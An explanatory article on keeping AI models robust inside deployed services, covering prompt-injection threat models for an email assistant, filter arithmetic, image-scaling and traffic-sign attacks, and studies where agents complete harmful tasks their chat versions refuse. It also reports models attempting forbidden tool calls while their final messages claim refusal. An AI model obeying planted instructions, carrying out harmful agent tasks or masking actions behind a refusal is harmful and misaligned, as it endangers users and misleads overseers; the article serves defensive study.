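# Keeping AI Models Robust to Adversarial Inputs Inside Deployed Services

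## What a deployed service adds to a model, and how robustness is measured

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning system to keep working as intended while someone tries to make it misbehave. Much of the early research tested models on their own. A researcher would alter a picture too slightly for a person to notice, feed it to an image classifier, and check whether the label changed. Large language models, the text systems behind chatbots, raised the same problem for words. But almost everyone uses a model through a service, in which developers have surrounded it with filters, search, software tools, and permission rules. Any of these can stop an attack, but some also give attackers a way in that the model alone did not have.

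A service can be more or less robust than the model inside it. A defence that worked when researchers tested the model alone may fail when another component alters the input before it reaches the model. A permission rule may also block the harm whether or not the defence works. The difference between model and service robustness is greatest for agents, which are models that carry out a task over several steps by calling tools. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys such systems and argues that people should judge them as whole systems rather than by single answers. An attack that produces a misleading paragraph in a chat window can trigger a real action when an agent reads the same text, and a model that refuses a request in chat may not refuse it when acting as an agent.

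### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's inbox. The request is one line long and entirely honest.

The request first reaches an input filter. This is usually a safety classifier, which flags harmful inputs or outputs using either a separate model or the main model's internal state. The request is harmless, so it passes to a router, which decides which model answers. Summarising is easy, so the router may well pick a small, cheap model over the strongest one available. That choice matters for security because the two models may have had different safety training. The chosen model then receives the request together with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the service's developer.

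The main model does not have the emails yet, so it issues a tool call, which is a request for software to do something, in this case fetch today's messages. The software finds them and adds their text to the model's input, a step known as retrieval. The input is now a single long text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and, say, forty emails from people the user may never have met. The model writes its summary, and an output filter checks it before the user sees it. If the model also requests an action, such as replying to a message or accepting a meeting, a permission check written in ordinary code determines whether the action goes ahead, perhaps after asking the user.

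Real services arrange these parts differently and add others. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a preprocessor rewrites the query before any model answers it, one model splits the job among several applications, another assembles the results, and a filter model checks the final response. The main model may therefore never receive the user's words as typed. Qi and colleagues group checks by the stage of an agent's work: input filters, verification of the plan against fixed constraints, permission gates and sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) when the agent acts, anomaly detection afterwards, and logs throughout.

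In the inbox example, an outsider's text enters at retrieval, because anyone who can email the user can put text in the model's input. The input filter has already run by then, so no component has checked the text unless the developer runs a second filter on retrieved content. The text can then end up in the summary, in the details of a later tool call, in the input to the output filter (often a language model itself), and, if the assistant keeps a memory, in later sessions. Web pages, shared documents and calendar invitations can bring in an outsider's text in the same way. The user's own request is also an entry point when the user is the attacker.

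*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) traces many of the security problems of language model applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. It compares this weakness to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command.

### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections

An adversarial input is one made by someone who wants the model or service to misbehave, such as an altered picture or a cleverly worded question. For language models, the two kinds that matter most are jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes or supplies to get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions that someone has planted in content the model reads while doing a task for another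 person.

In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the attacker is a third party and, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, the user is often the person harmed. Jailbreaks tend to seek content that is objectionable in itself, so a filter can look for that content. An injected instruction can be as ordinary as a request to forward a message, which a filter that searches for dangerous topics will pass. That request is reasonable when it comes from the owner of the mailbox, so a defence has to consider where the instruction came from. A model that receives everything as one run of text may have little information about the source.

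The categories overlap. Text planted by an outsider can use jailbreak techniques, and when the assistant is an agent, its user can try to attack the service through the agent's tools.

### Defences in the model and around it

A model-level defence is one that developers train or build into the model itself. The standard example is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, so that it gives the developer's and the user's instructions priority over any in a retrieved document.

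System-level defences are placed around the model. They include classifiers, permission rules, requests for user confirmation, paraphrasing an input before the model reads it, limiting how many queries one account can make, and suspending accounts that keep attacking. A classifier that reads the main model's internal state is a borderline case, but it counts as system-level because it does not change the model's own behaviour.

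Neither sort of defence is guaranteed to work. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work, and collect theoretical results that are discouraging. One is that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. Another, by Tramèr, shows that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, which is itself a hard problem.

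A proof that adversarial inputs exist, without a method for finding them, should worry a developer less than it might seem. An attacker would need unlimited time to exploit such a proof, and real attackers have limited budgets.

Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing before release, because it can close off many routes of attack and make an attack require more resources than would-be attackers can or will spend.

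They also advise designing the application on the assumption that some attacks on the model will succeed. A developer can, for instance, split the work among several models with different permissions, or let the model reach untrusted sources only through narrow, well-defined interfaces. This can make a model-level defence unnecessary for a particular harm. For example, a model that cannot send anything out of the service cannot leak the user's mail, even if an email has completely deceived it.

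### From threat model to defence

A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and what they want. Without one, "robust" has no definite meaning, because every defence works against some attackers.

The common vocabulary for threat models comes from a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, whose latest final edition the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft of the next edition, which focuses on attacks on agents and has a new index for them. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December.

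The 2025 edition sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal:

- **Availability breakdown:** other people can no longer use the service properly.
- **Integrity violation:** the system produces what the attacker wants instead of what it should.
- **Privacy compromise:** restricted information gets out.
- **Misuse enablement:** the attacker gets around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use.

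It also sorts them by capability. An attacker with *query access* can send requests to the model. One with *resource control* can alter documents or web pages that the model will read. *Training data control* and *model control*, the ability to alter the training data or the model itself, matter less for a service whose operator keeps the model on its own machines. The last dimension is the attacker's knowledge of the system, which ranges from white-box (everything) through gray-box to black-box (little or nothing beyond what normal use reveals). Outsiders usually have only black-box knowledge of a commercial service, but researchers also study white-box attacks to learn how a defence performs in the worst case.

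For the inbox assistant, two threat models look like this:

| | The user attacks | The sender of an email attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Can change | Their own requests (query access) | Text that the assistant retrieves (resource control) |
| Can see | The assistant's answers and refusals | Often nothing, unless the assistant replies |
| Wants | Content the model should refuse (misuse enablement) | The user's private mail (privacy compromise) |
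| Defences that follow | Safety training, classifiers on requests and answers, account suspension | Filters on retrieved text, training to rank instructions by source, limits on outgoing actions |

The right-hand column shows how a defence follows from a threat model. The sender can obtain private mail only if the assistant reads the planted text, the model follows it, the model has access to private material, and that material leaves the service. Preventing any one of these is enough to stop the attack. A filter on retrieved text is meant to prevent the first, training the second, and a confirmation request the last. Email and calendar agents now have their own formal threat model, which uses the same kind of reasoning.

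A defence derived this way protects only against the attacker it assumes. If the sender wants to make the summary false instead of stealing mail, the confirmation request does not help, because a false summary requires no outgoing action. Flaws in the ordinary software and hardware around the model also matter, even though the NIST taxonomy leaves them to traditional cybersecurity. Banerjee and colleagues showed that such flaws can undo a pipeline's protections.

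### What a test counts

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or test scenarios in which the attack reaches its goal. Readers need to know which is meant, because the two rates can differ widely for the same test and both be correct. Suppose testers make 20 attempts at each of 50 scenarios, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 5%. If those successes fall in 25 different scenarios, the rate per scenario is 50%.

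The measured success rate also depends on what counts as an attack reaching its goal. A tester who looks only at the model counts a success as soon as the model generates a request to send the private email, whereas an end-to-end test, which covers the whole service, counts one only if the final harm occurs and the email is sent. End-to-end figures are the ones that should matter to users, but they can hide a weak model. If the model follows every injected instruction and a single permission rule blocks every resulting action, the end-to-end success rate is zero until somebody relaxes the rule.

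Tests also differ in how hard the attacker tries. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks made without knowledge of the defence. It is easy to run and repeat, and it allows comparisons between systems. In an adaptive test, the attacker adjusts to the defence, either from knowledge of how it works or by trial and error. Adaptive testing is often done through red-teaming, in which people or software carry out authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses.

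A good static result is weak evidence on its own. Vassilev and colleagues write that new defences often look very powerful and then quickly fall to attacks their inventors did not foresee. They want researchers to try to break the defences they propose, but concede that this is difficult and slow, which is why many evaluations fall short. Even a serious adaptive test may miss what an attacker with more time, money or luck would find, and its result may no longer hold once the developer updates the model or someone invents a new attack. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST presents it as support for continuous monitoring and updating as the security model for AI systems.

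A defence can also produce false positives, which are honest requests that it wrongly blocks. An attack success rate means little without the false positive rate, because a filter that blocks everything stops every attack. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend measuring robustness and ordinary performance together for any new defence. Improving one often worsens the other, so there is often no single best choice.

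### The arithmetic of layers and repeated attempts

Here is a worked example with invented numbers. A model fails on 10% of the attacks in some test set, and a filter misses 10% of them. How many get past both? The general rule is

share past both = share that fools the model × share of *those* that the filter also misses.

Suppose 10% of attacks fool a model and a filter misses 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, the filter misses 10% of the attacks that fool the model, so 1% of all attacks get through. If the same attacks fool both, 10% get through and the filter adds no protection. If the filter misses 40% of the attacks that fool the model, 4% get through. Fewer than 1% may get through if the developer built the filter specifically to catch attacks that fool the model. The filter's overall miss rate therefore doesn't show how much protection it adds. That depends on its miss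 rate on attacks that fool the model, which can be measured only by testing the two together.

Independence between a filter's failures and the model's is a poor default assumption. Vassilev and colleagues warn that detection systems may have "correlated failures" with the models they monitor. One likely reason is that the filter is often a language model too, trained on similar text, so the same inputs are unfamiliar to both. A second reason is that the 1% figure describes attacks drawn at random from a test set, whereas an adaptive attacker searches for inputs that beat both layers. A permission check written in ordinary code is more likely to fail independently, because the wording that misleads a language model has no effect on it. Its failures have other causes, such as a rule that is too loose or a user who clicks "yes" without reading.

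Now let the attacker try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − (0.99)^100 ≈ 63%.

With the filter in place, an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success. Against the model alone, where each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, seven would be enough. The filter therefore multiplies the number of attempts needed by about ten, which is useful, but a person can make 69 attempts in an afternoon and a program can make them in minutes.

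Real attempts are also seldom independent, so the formula can underestimate or overestimate the risk. If an attacker learns from each refusal, the risk rises faster than the formula predicts. But an average success rate of 1% might mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the others. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at one randomly chosen scenario then still has only a 1% chance of success. The operator can also act between attempts by suspending the account or repairing the flaw. With indirect prompt injection, one email sent to 100 people makes 100 attempts at once. If they all use the same assistant, the attempts will tend to succeed or fail together, and the operator has no time to react between them.

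Adding filters can also block more honest requests. Two independent filters that each wrongly block 1% of honest requests together block 1 − (0.99)^2, or about 2%. If both filters block the same honest requests, the total stays at 1%. Correlation between filters therefore reduces the number of honest requests blocked, although it undermines the security of a layered defence.

Whether two percent is tolerable depends on what the filters check. Suppose one email in 10,000 is adversarial, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of honest mail. In a million emails, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks and flags 9,999 innocent messages, so fewer than 1% of the flagged emails are adversarial. False positives also accumulate for agents, because a service may check every step. At a false positive rate of 1% per tool call, again assuming independence, an honest task with 20 tool calls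 has about an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. If this happens too often, users start approving everything or the developer loosens the filter.

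## Image classifiers behind resizing steps and inside driving software

The debate over whether a model's weaknesses matter inside a larger system began with image models, years before companies deployed language-model agents. It ran from about 2020 to 2025. The models are now old, so their success rates are a poor guide to current products, but the reasons why other components helped or hurt are still more relevant.

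*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes what the researchers, who had full access to the software and the models, learned from attacking deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. They thought the usual robustness test, which uses slightly altered images, was based on wrong assumptions about the attacker. Someone who can upload a picture to a service can replace the whole picture and has no reason to stop at slight changes, while someone who can only hold things up to a camera cannot set individual pixels.

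In the systems the team attacked, the flaws often lay in ordinary program logic that combined the outputs of several models. One model would let an invalid input through, and the next would then process data its designers had not planned for. Making each model more accurate does not fix that kind of flaw. However, the surrounding system also made attacks harder. Even with complete knowledge of the software and the models, attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so the team recommended making attacks harder still by having services stop answering after several suspicious inputs.

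They also had a practical reason to prefer system-level defences. Other software comes to depend on a model's particular outputs, which makes the model slow to replace, so a known weakness can stay in service for a long time. Adding defence algorithms around the unchanged model allowed faster repairs than retraining.

The paper does not name any product or give success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often any of this happened. It also does not settle whether a single input could defeat both a model and the component that protects it.

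### A resizing step in front of a classifier

An image classifier usually expects pictures of a fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so software shrinks each picture first. An original of 672 by 672 pixels has nine times as many pixels as the shrunken copy, and some common resizing methods compute the copy mostly from a small share of them. A picture can therefore look like one thing to a person at full size and like something else after shrinking. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring and colleagues, 2020) traced this weakness to the mathematics of resizing, so it does not depend on which classifier is used.

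Different researchers proposed defences for the resizing step and for the classifier. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) tested attacks that exploit weaknesses in both. Their attacker could send pictures to the system and see only its final decision. They compared attacks on the whole pipeline with attacks on the classifier alone, and tried the combined attack against five defences for the resizing step.

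Four of the five defences failed. They assumed the attacker wanted to hide a completely different picture inside the original, which takes large changes and leaves traces. But when the classifier itself is easy to fool, the hidden picture can be almost the same as the visible one, with a slight alteration that makes the classifier get it wrong, so there is much less to detect. Defences for the classifier also had a gap, because they assumed the attacker would alter the exact image the model receives, with no faulty step in between.

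The weak resizing step also made the classifier easier to fool, which testing each defence separately would have missed. The attacker needed a smaller change to the picture for the same number of queries, and succeeded more often when the size of the change was held fixed. Gao and colleagues saw the same improvements in the attack against Tencent's commercial image analysis interface.

In their conference talk, *The Interplay Between Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Systems*, Gao and colleagues summarised the lesson as "Fix bugs, not attacks." Replacing a faulty resizing method with one that gives every pixel its proper weight would remove the fault, whereas a defence that recognises known exploits leaves it in place. The classifier would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, and they said that preventing these remained an open problem.

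### Fooling the detector without fooling the car

In driving software, the other components mostly helped the defender. An object detector finds and labels the objects in each frame of video. Researchers had repeatedly shown that a printed pattern on a STOP sign could make a detector miss the sign, and they usually reported the share of frames in which this happened. But a car acts on detections from multiple frames. Tracking software links them over time, a planner chooses what to do, and a controller brakes or steers.

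Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether these attacks would make a car run the stop sign. They tested five pairings of three published attacks with four detectors, and filmed printed signs from a real road to measure how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then made the detector in a simulated car miss the sign at the same rates. The car also used a standard tracker, a planner from the driving project Baidu Apollo, and controls that included some from another project, OpenPilot. They did ten runs at each of three speeds between 25 and 35 miles per hour, and counted a violation if the car went past the stop line.

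Averaged over distance, the attacks hid the stop sign from the detector between 5% and 71% of the time. But the car still stopped for the altered sign at every speed at which it stopped for an unaltered one.

The tracker explains most of this. It drops an object only after the detector has missed it in several consecutive frames, and the detector found the sign often enough before the car had to brake. Suppose a detector misses a sign in 70% of frames, independently each time. The chance that it misses a given run of six frames is 0.7^6, or about 12%. For 40 frames it is less than one in a million. (Real trackers vary about that much in how long they wait.)

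Independence is an assumption of the simulation, which drew each miss at random. On a real road, misses may cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, which would make long gaps more common. However, Evtimov and colleagues noticed that predictions for physical attack objects vary a lot from frame to frame, which is some evidence against clustering.

A rate of zero in ten runs is also weaker than it sounds. At 95% confidence, it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. And further simulations by Wang and colleagues gave much higher rates:

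| What the attack hid | Attack | Setting | Share of runs ending in a violation or collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP sign | Five published pairs | Standard | 0% |
| STOP sign | One published pair | Six combinations of tracking and braking settings | 18% on average, up to 50% |
| Pedestrian | One published attack on three detectors | Three speeds | 47% on average |
| STOP sign | Redesigned for the whole driving system | Standard | About 70% on average |

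In the second row, all the violations occurred with gentle braking. When the car could brake harder, the violation rate was zero with every tracker, because the car had more time to detect the sign before it was too late to stop. Engineers presumably choose a braking setting for comfort and ordinary safety, but here it also determined whether an attack worked.

The last row is a reason not to rely on the first. The published attacks targeted only the detector, so the test that gave zero was a static test of the whole system. Once Wang and colleagues adapted the attacks to the system, the tracker no longer gave much protection. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector and did not test the result on a real car.

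### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether that was typical by trying published attacks on four recent car models from popular brands. They knew nothing about the cars' software, so they prepared the altered signs against public detectors and hoped the effect would carry over.

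The tests covered three attacks, each in two versions, and two kinds of sign. Not every car recognises both kinds, so there were 30 combinations of attack version, sign and car, each run three times. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. The attacks succeeded in every run of two combinations, both against the STOP-sign function of the same car, and failed in every run of the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

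The tests took place on the roof of a car park, in sunshine, at five miles per hour. They come closer to an end-to-end test than a count of frames does, but they checked only what the display showed, so they do not establish whether a driver or a car would have missed the stop.

Three of the four cars continued to register a sign after it was hidden. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Those three cars cleared the sign only after passing its position. An attack therefore needs to succeed for only a moment to make such a car register a nonexistent sign, but it has to work during the whole approach to hide a real one.

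Divide the approach into *m* stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and let *x* be the chance that the attack works in any one of them. If the stretches are independent, then

chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − x)^m.

With *x* at 50% and five stretches, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and faking about 97%. Counting frames would give 50% for both. Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of three published hiding attacks this way, using tests in which the attacker knew the detector. The averages fell from 48–87% to 5–45%. For one attack with both a hiding and a faking version, the faking version had looked weaker before the recalculation, but its rate was now 88%, compared with 45% for the hiding version.

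A car maker who added memory as a defence would therefore need to know which attack to expect.

Memory probably does not explain all of the cars' resistance, however. The only car without memory resisted every attack, while the car that two attacks fooled has it. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as a possible major factor. Without access to the manufacturers' software, they could not say why one car's STOP-sign function was so much weaker than the rest.

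### When changing the system is enough

If other components matter this much, a developer might do better to work on them than on the model. The first half of Hooda's doctoral thesis, *Robustness of Multi-Component Machine Learning Systems* (2025), adapts existing evaluation methods to account for the components around a model. The second half presents system designs in which ordinary software compensates for the model's weaknesses. Designs that limit what a fooled language model can do use the same idea.

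In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (first posted in 2023, published in 2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most companies have no immediate need for a robust model. They say that training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model, and that the result is usually less accurate on inputs that haven't been tampered with.

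They support this with a simple calculation. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy that the developer gives up for robustness. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else, and that all errors cost the same. Leaving training costs aside, the two models then break even when

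z = p × A.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, which is less than one percentage point lower. The assumptions about how the two models handle attacks both favour the robust model, so the argument is quite strong if all errors are equally harmful.

Equal costs are the weak point, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. A borrower who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, whereas a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs *r* times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even point becomes

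z = rpA / (1 − p + rp).

With the same accuracy and the same share of attacks, the robust model can give up almost nine percentage points if the harm is ten times as great. If the harm is a hundred times as great, it can give up about 48, so almost any robust model is better than the ordinary one.

Even then, there may be a cheaper barrier. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card to sign up, adding hand-written rules, retraining the model regularly so that old attacks expire, and having people check a random sample of its decisions. In one of their cases, attackers used stolen photographs and deepfakes to fool the face recognition that a Chinese government tax system used to approve invoices, and took $77 million. Even though errors were so costly, Raff and colleagues would have chosen in-person registration and cryptographic keys over spending money on a better face recogniser.

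A model that sorts a company's own photo archive meets the conditions, since no outsider supplies the inputs and a mistake does little harm. A paid image service may also meet them, because an attacker who learns from its answers needs many queries, and the operator can limit them or close the account. Anti-virus software that runs on the customer's computer does not meet them, because an attacker can buy a copy and experiment on it in private. Raff and colleagues concede that a robust model is one of the few real options there. They also recommend one for governments, banks, and companies whose models end up inside other companies' products, if a risk assessment shows that the model is a likely target.

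Whether attacks are rare is harder to establish. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concluded that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than ordinary security incidents. But a survey can count only the attacks that somebody noticed, and the rate could rise. Raff and colleagues expect that as companies improve their ordinary security, fooling the model will eventually become the easiest way to attack them.

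Traffic-sign recognition meets only some of the conditions. Attacks are presumably very rare, and a missed STOP sign is about as dangerous whether a sticker or low sun caused it. But anyone can alter the input with a sticker, and anyone can buy the car and practise attacks on it. A stored map of STOP signs might serve as the cheaper barrier. Wang and colleagues searched the websites and manuals of 13 brands that offer sign recognition and, for 12 of them, found no evidence that the car checks its camera against any other source.

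## A chat model turned into a browser agent

The software around a language model can make attacks easier, unlike the tracker in the simulated car, which made attacks on the object detector harder. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave the same harmful requests to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, both as an ordinary chatbot and inside a web agent that operates a browser for its user. The chatbot refused every request. The agent complied with 46.6% of them, though that figure includes some runs in which no harm occurred.

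The attacker here is the user, who wants the service to do something its developer has forbidden, such as sending an email that tricks someone into giving away personal information. (Attackers can also target a browser agent by putting indirect prompt injections in web pages, but that is a different threat model.) The usual defence is refusal training, a model-level defence in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. GPT-4o had the same refusal training in both settings.

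### The parts of the agent

Chiang and colleagues used OpenHands, a popular framework for building agents. OpenHands has a language model rewrite the user's request as a goal, then puts that goal in the system prompt, which in a chatbot would contain only general guidelines. The system prompt also lists the actions the model may choose from, such as clicking a button or filling in a text box.

The model picks an action, the framework carries it out in the browser, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the agent reaches a step limit. The framework records past actions and page contents, and gives this record to the model before each new choice. Chiang and colleagues call the record the event stream.

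The model gets the request in new wording and in an unusual position, surrounded by a lot of other text, rather than as the plain question a chatbot would get. Its immediate job is to choose the next action.

### Adding the parts one at a time

To find out which parts mattered, Chiang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes components one by one. They used ten harmful requests and ran each three times, which makes 30 runs per configuration. Here are their percentages converted into numbers of runs:

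| Configuration | Clear refusal | No refusal | Harmful plan | Harm completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Chatbot with action list | 30 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Chatbot with goal in system prompt | 28 | 2 | 2 | – |
| The same, with action list, planning everything at once | 25 | 5 | 5 | – |
| The same, with action list, choosing one action at a time | 22 | 8 | 8 | – |
| Full agent (adds the record and a browser) | 16 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
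| Full agent without goal rewriting | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Full agent on real websites | 3 | 20 | 9 | 1 |

A dash means that the model had no browser, so it could not complete anything.

Chiang and colleagues blame three factors, the first of which is how the agent handles the user's goal. Putting the goal in the system prompt reduced clear refusals by only two on its own, but it seems to have allowed an action list to reduce them further. The list had no effect when the goal appeared only in the user's message. Once the goal was also in the system prompt, the list reduced clear refusals from 28 to 25 or 22. Their explanation is that safety training rarely, if ever, puts a user's request in the system prompt. They also suspect the rewriting step, which can soften a request or add details the user never supplied, sometimes without any check on whether the request is safe. Without rewriting,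 clear refusals rose from 16 to 20.

The second factor is how the model produces actions. A long list of permitted actions may distract it from the purpose of the task. Choosing one action at a time may make this worse, because filling in a subject line looks harmless even when the whole email does not. A model that writes out the full plan first is more likely to recognize the plan's purpose.

The third factor is the record of actions and observations, and adding it reduced clear refusals from 22 to 16. Chiang and colleagues suggest this happens because the input gets longer, web pages are complicated, and an agent that keeps adjusting to new observations may end up doing something it had at first declined to do. They added the record only after everything else was in place, so its effect on a plain chatbot is unknown.

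### What a yes-or-no score misses

Earlier studies mostly scored each attempt as a success or a failure. Chiang and colleagues used five levels:

1. **Clear denial:** the model refuses and stops.
2. **Soft denial:** the model refuses at some point but still takes at least one action.
3. **Non-denial:** the model never refuses.
4. **Harmful plan:** the model never refuses, and it produces a complete plan that would work.
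5. **Harmful action:** the agent also carries the plan out.

Every run falls into exactly one of the first three levels. The last two levels are subsets of non-denial, so the headline figure of 46.6% is the share of runs without any refusal. The agent completed the harmful task in 33.3% of runs.

Removing the goal-rewriting step produced four more clear refusals but did not change the number of completed harms. With the step in place, the agent had started work in those four runs but had not formed a workable harmful plan. A yes-or-no score would have missed the effect of rewriting if it counted only completed harms, and exaggerated it if it counted every run without a clear refusal as a failure.

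Chiang and colleagues describe agents that apologised, declined, and later did what the user had asked. On their scale, such a run is a soft denial and cannot also count as a harmful action, so the completion figures may be slightly too low.

The choice of websites made a bigger difference. Most of the browser runs used mock versions of sites such as Gmail and LinkedIn, which let researchers test harmful tasks without hurting anyone. On real sites, the agent clearly refused in only three of 30 runs, compared with 16 on the mock ones, although Chiang and colleagues had expected that a model might recognise a mock site as fake and become more lenient. The agent also completed the harm only once on real sites, compared with ten times on mock ones. It would therefore look much safer on real sites if the test counted completed harms, but much less safe if it counted refusals.

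The completion rate was probably low because real pages were too complicated for the agent to operate. This accidentally protected people in 2025, but the protection disappears as agents become more competent. The fall in refusals is harder to explain. Real pages are also longer and messier, and the experiment did not separate the effects of length and messiness from the effect of the pages being real.

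### How strong the evidence is

Chiang and colleagues presented the study at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. Like many workshop papers, it is small, covering one model, one framework and ten requests. People did most of the grading, and checked whether harmful plans would work by following them. Human grading suits a scale with fine distinctions, but it makes the results harder to reproduce.

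The overall difference between chatbot and agent is still convincing. Even if the three runs of each request always agreed, leaving effectively ten observations per configuration, the result would be zero requests out of ten against about five. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

The evidence about individual components is much weaker. Even if all 30 runs were independent, none of the three steps from the chatbot to the full agent (putting the goal in the system prompt, choosing one action at a time, and adding the record) would be statistically significant at the 5% level. Two other single changes in the table would be significant. One is the switch from mock to real websites. The other is putting the goal in the system prompt of a model that already chooses one action at a time from a list, which reduced clear refusals from 30 to 22. The ablation is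 therefore useful for generating hypotheses, but not for ranking the components by importance.

The mock websites came from a larger benchmark of 100 harmful browser tasks. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on these tasks, also with OpenHands. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. The gap varied a lot between models and was smallest for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1, which attempted 11% and 10% as agents. The rates include failed attempts, and GPT-4o judged what counted as an attempt.

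Kumar and colleagues also tested whether long inputs or access to tools could explain the agents' greater compliance. When they put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) before each chat request, only Gemini 1.5 became noticeably more compliant. So length alone probably does not explain GPT-4o's behaviour, although Chiang and colleagues offer it as one reason for the effect of the record. Giving the models tools without the rest of the agent also made little difference. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the most likely cause was a lack of safety training in agent settings.

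*AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests to agents that call tools, had reported similar results. It compared these requests with similar ones in chat, and both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more often in chat. With a fixed jailbreak template added, Claude refused 72.7% of requests in chat and 29.5% as an agent. Training a model on chat conversations does not automatically cover the inputs that an agent framework produces, even when the user wants the same thing.

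Developers also cannot assume that all models refuse harmful tasks equally often. On *SafeArena* (2025), a benchmark for web agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of directly worded harmful tasks, while Qwen-2-VL-72B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), hardly ever refused. The problem extends to coding agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a test in which putting models inside such agents raised the attack success rate by a factor of 1.6 on average.

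### Newer models

The models in those studies are now about two years old. Work from 2026 has found the gap in newer models too, with a few signs that it is narrowing.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in simulated workplaces from regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals and law. They looked for runs in which a model attempted a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its final message. Someone monitoring only the text would count these runs as refusals. All six models did this at least occasionally, even with a system prompt that told them to check whether each action was authorised. The rate was highest for GPT-5.2 with a system prompt that encouraged tool use, when 79% of its written refusals came with a forbidden tool call. For Claude the figure was 7%.

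Some of those runs may be less bad than they look, because the tool calls come before the final message. A model may have looked something up, recognised the problem, and then declined to pass it on. The comparison between models is also unreliable. With a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, but Claude often used no tools. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

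The nearest thing to a larger version of the 2025 ablation is Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They took harmful tasks from *AgentHarm* and moved eight open-weight models from chat to tool use in stages. A system prompt written for an agent, with no tools, had little effect on refusals. Showing the models the relevant tools lowered the refusal rate in all eight, even though the instructions still told them to answer in ordinary prose. Telling them to act lowered it further. The total drop ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points:

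| Refusal rate | Chat | Agent-style prompt | Tools visible | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B (smallest drop) | 94% | 94% | 85% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (largest drop) | 94% | 96% | 40% | 10% |

Kumar and colleagues had found little effect from tools alone, so the component that weakens refusals may differ between models. Scoring may also explain the different results, because Rodríguez and colleagues used a judge model for the chat answers but looked for actual tool calls when the models were acting, which is not quite the same test.

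They also examined the models' internal states. A simple detector built from chat examples could still tell harmful tool requests from harmless ones fairly well. Given one of each, it scored the harmful one higher 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. So the internal states still reflected the harm, but it took a stronger signal to make the models refuse. That is encouraging for safety classifiers that read these states.

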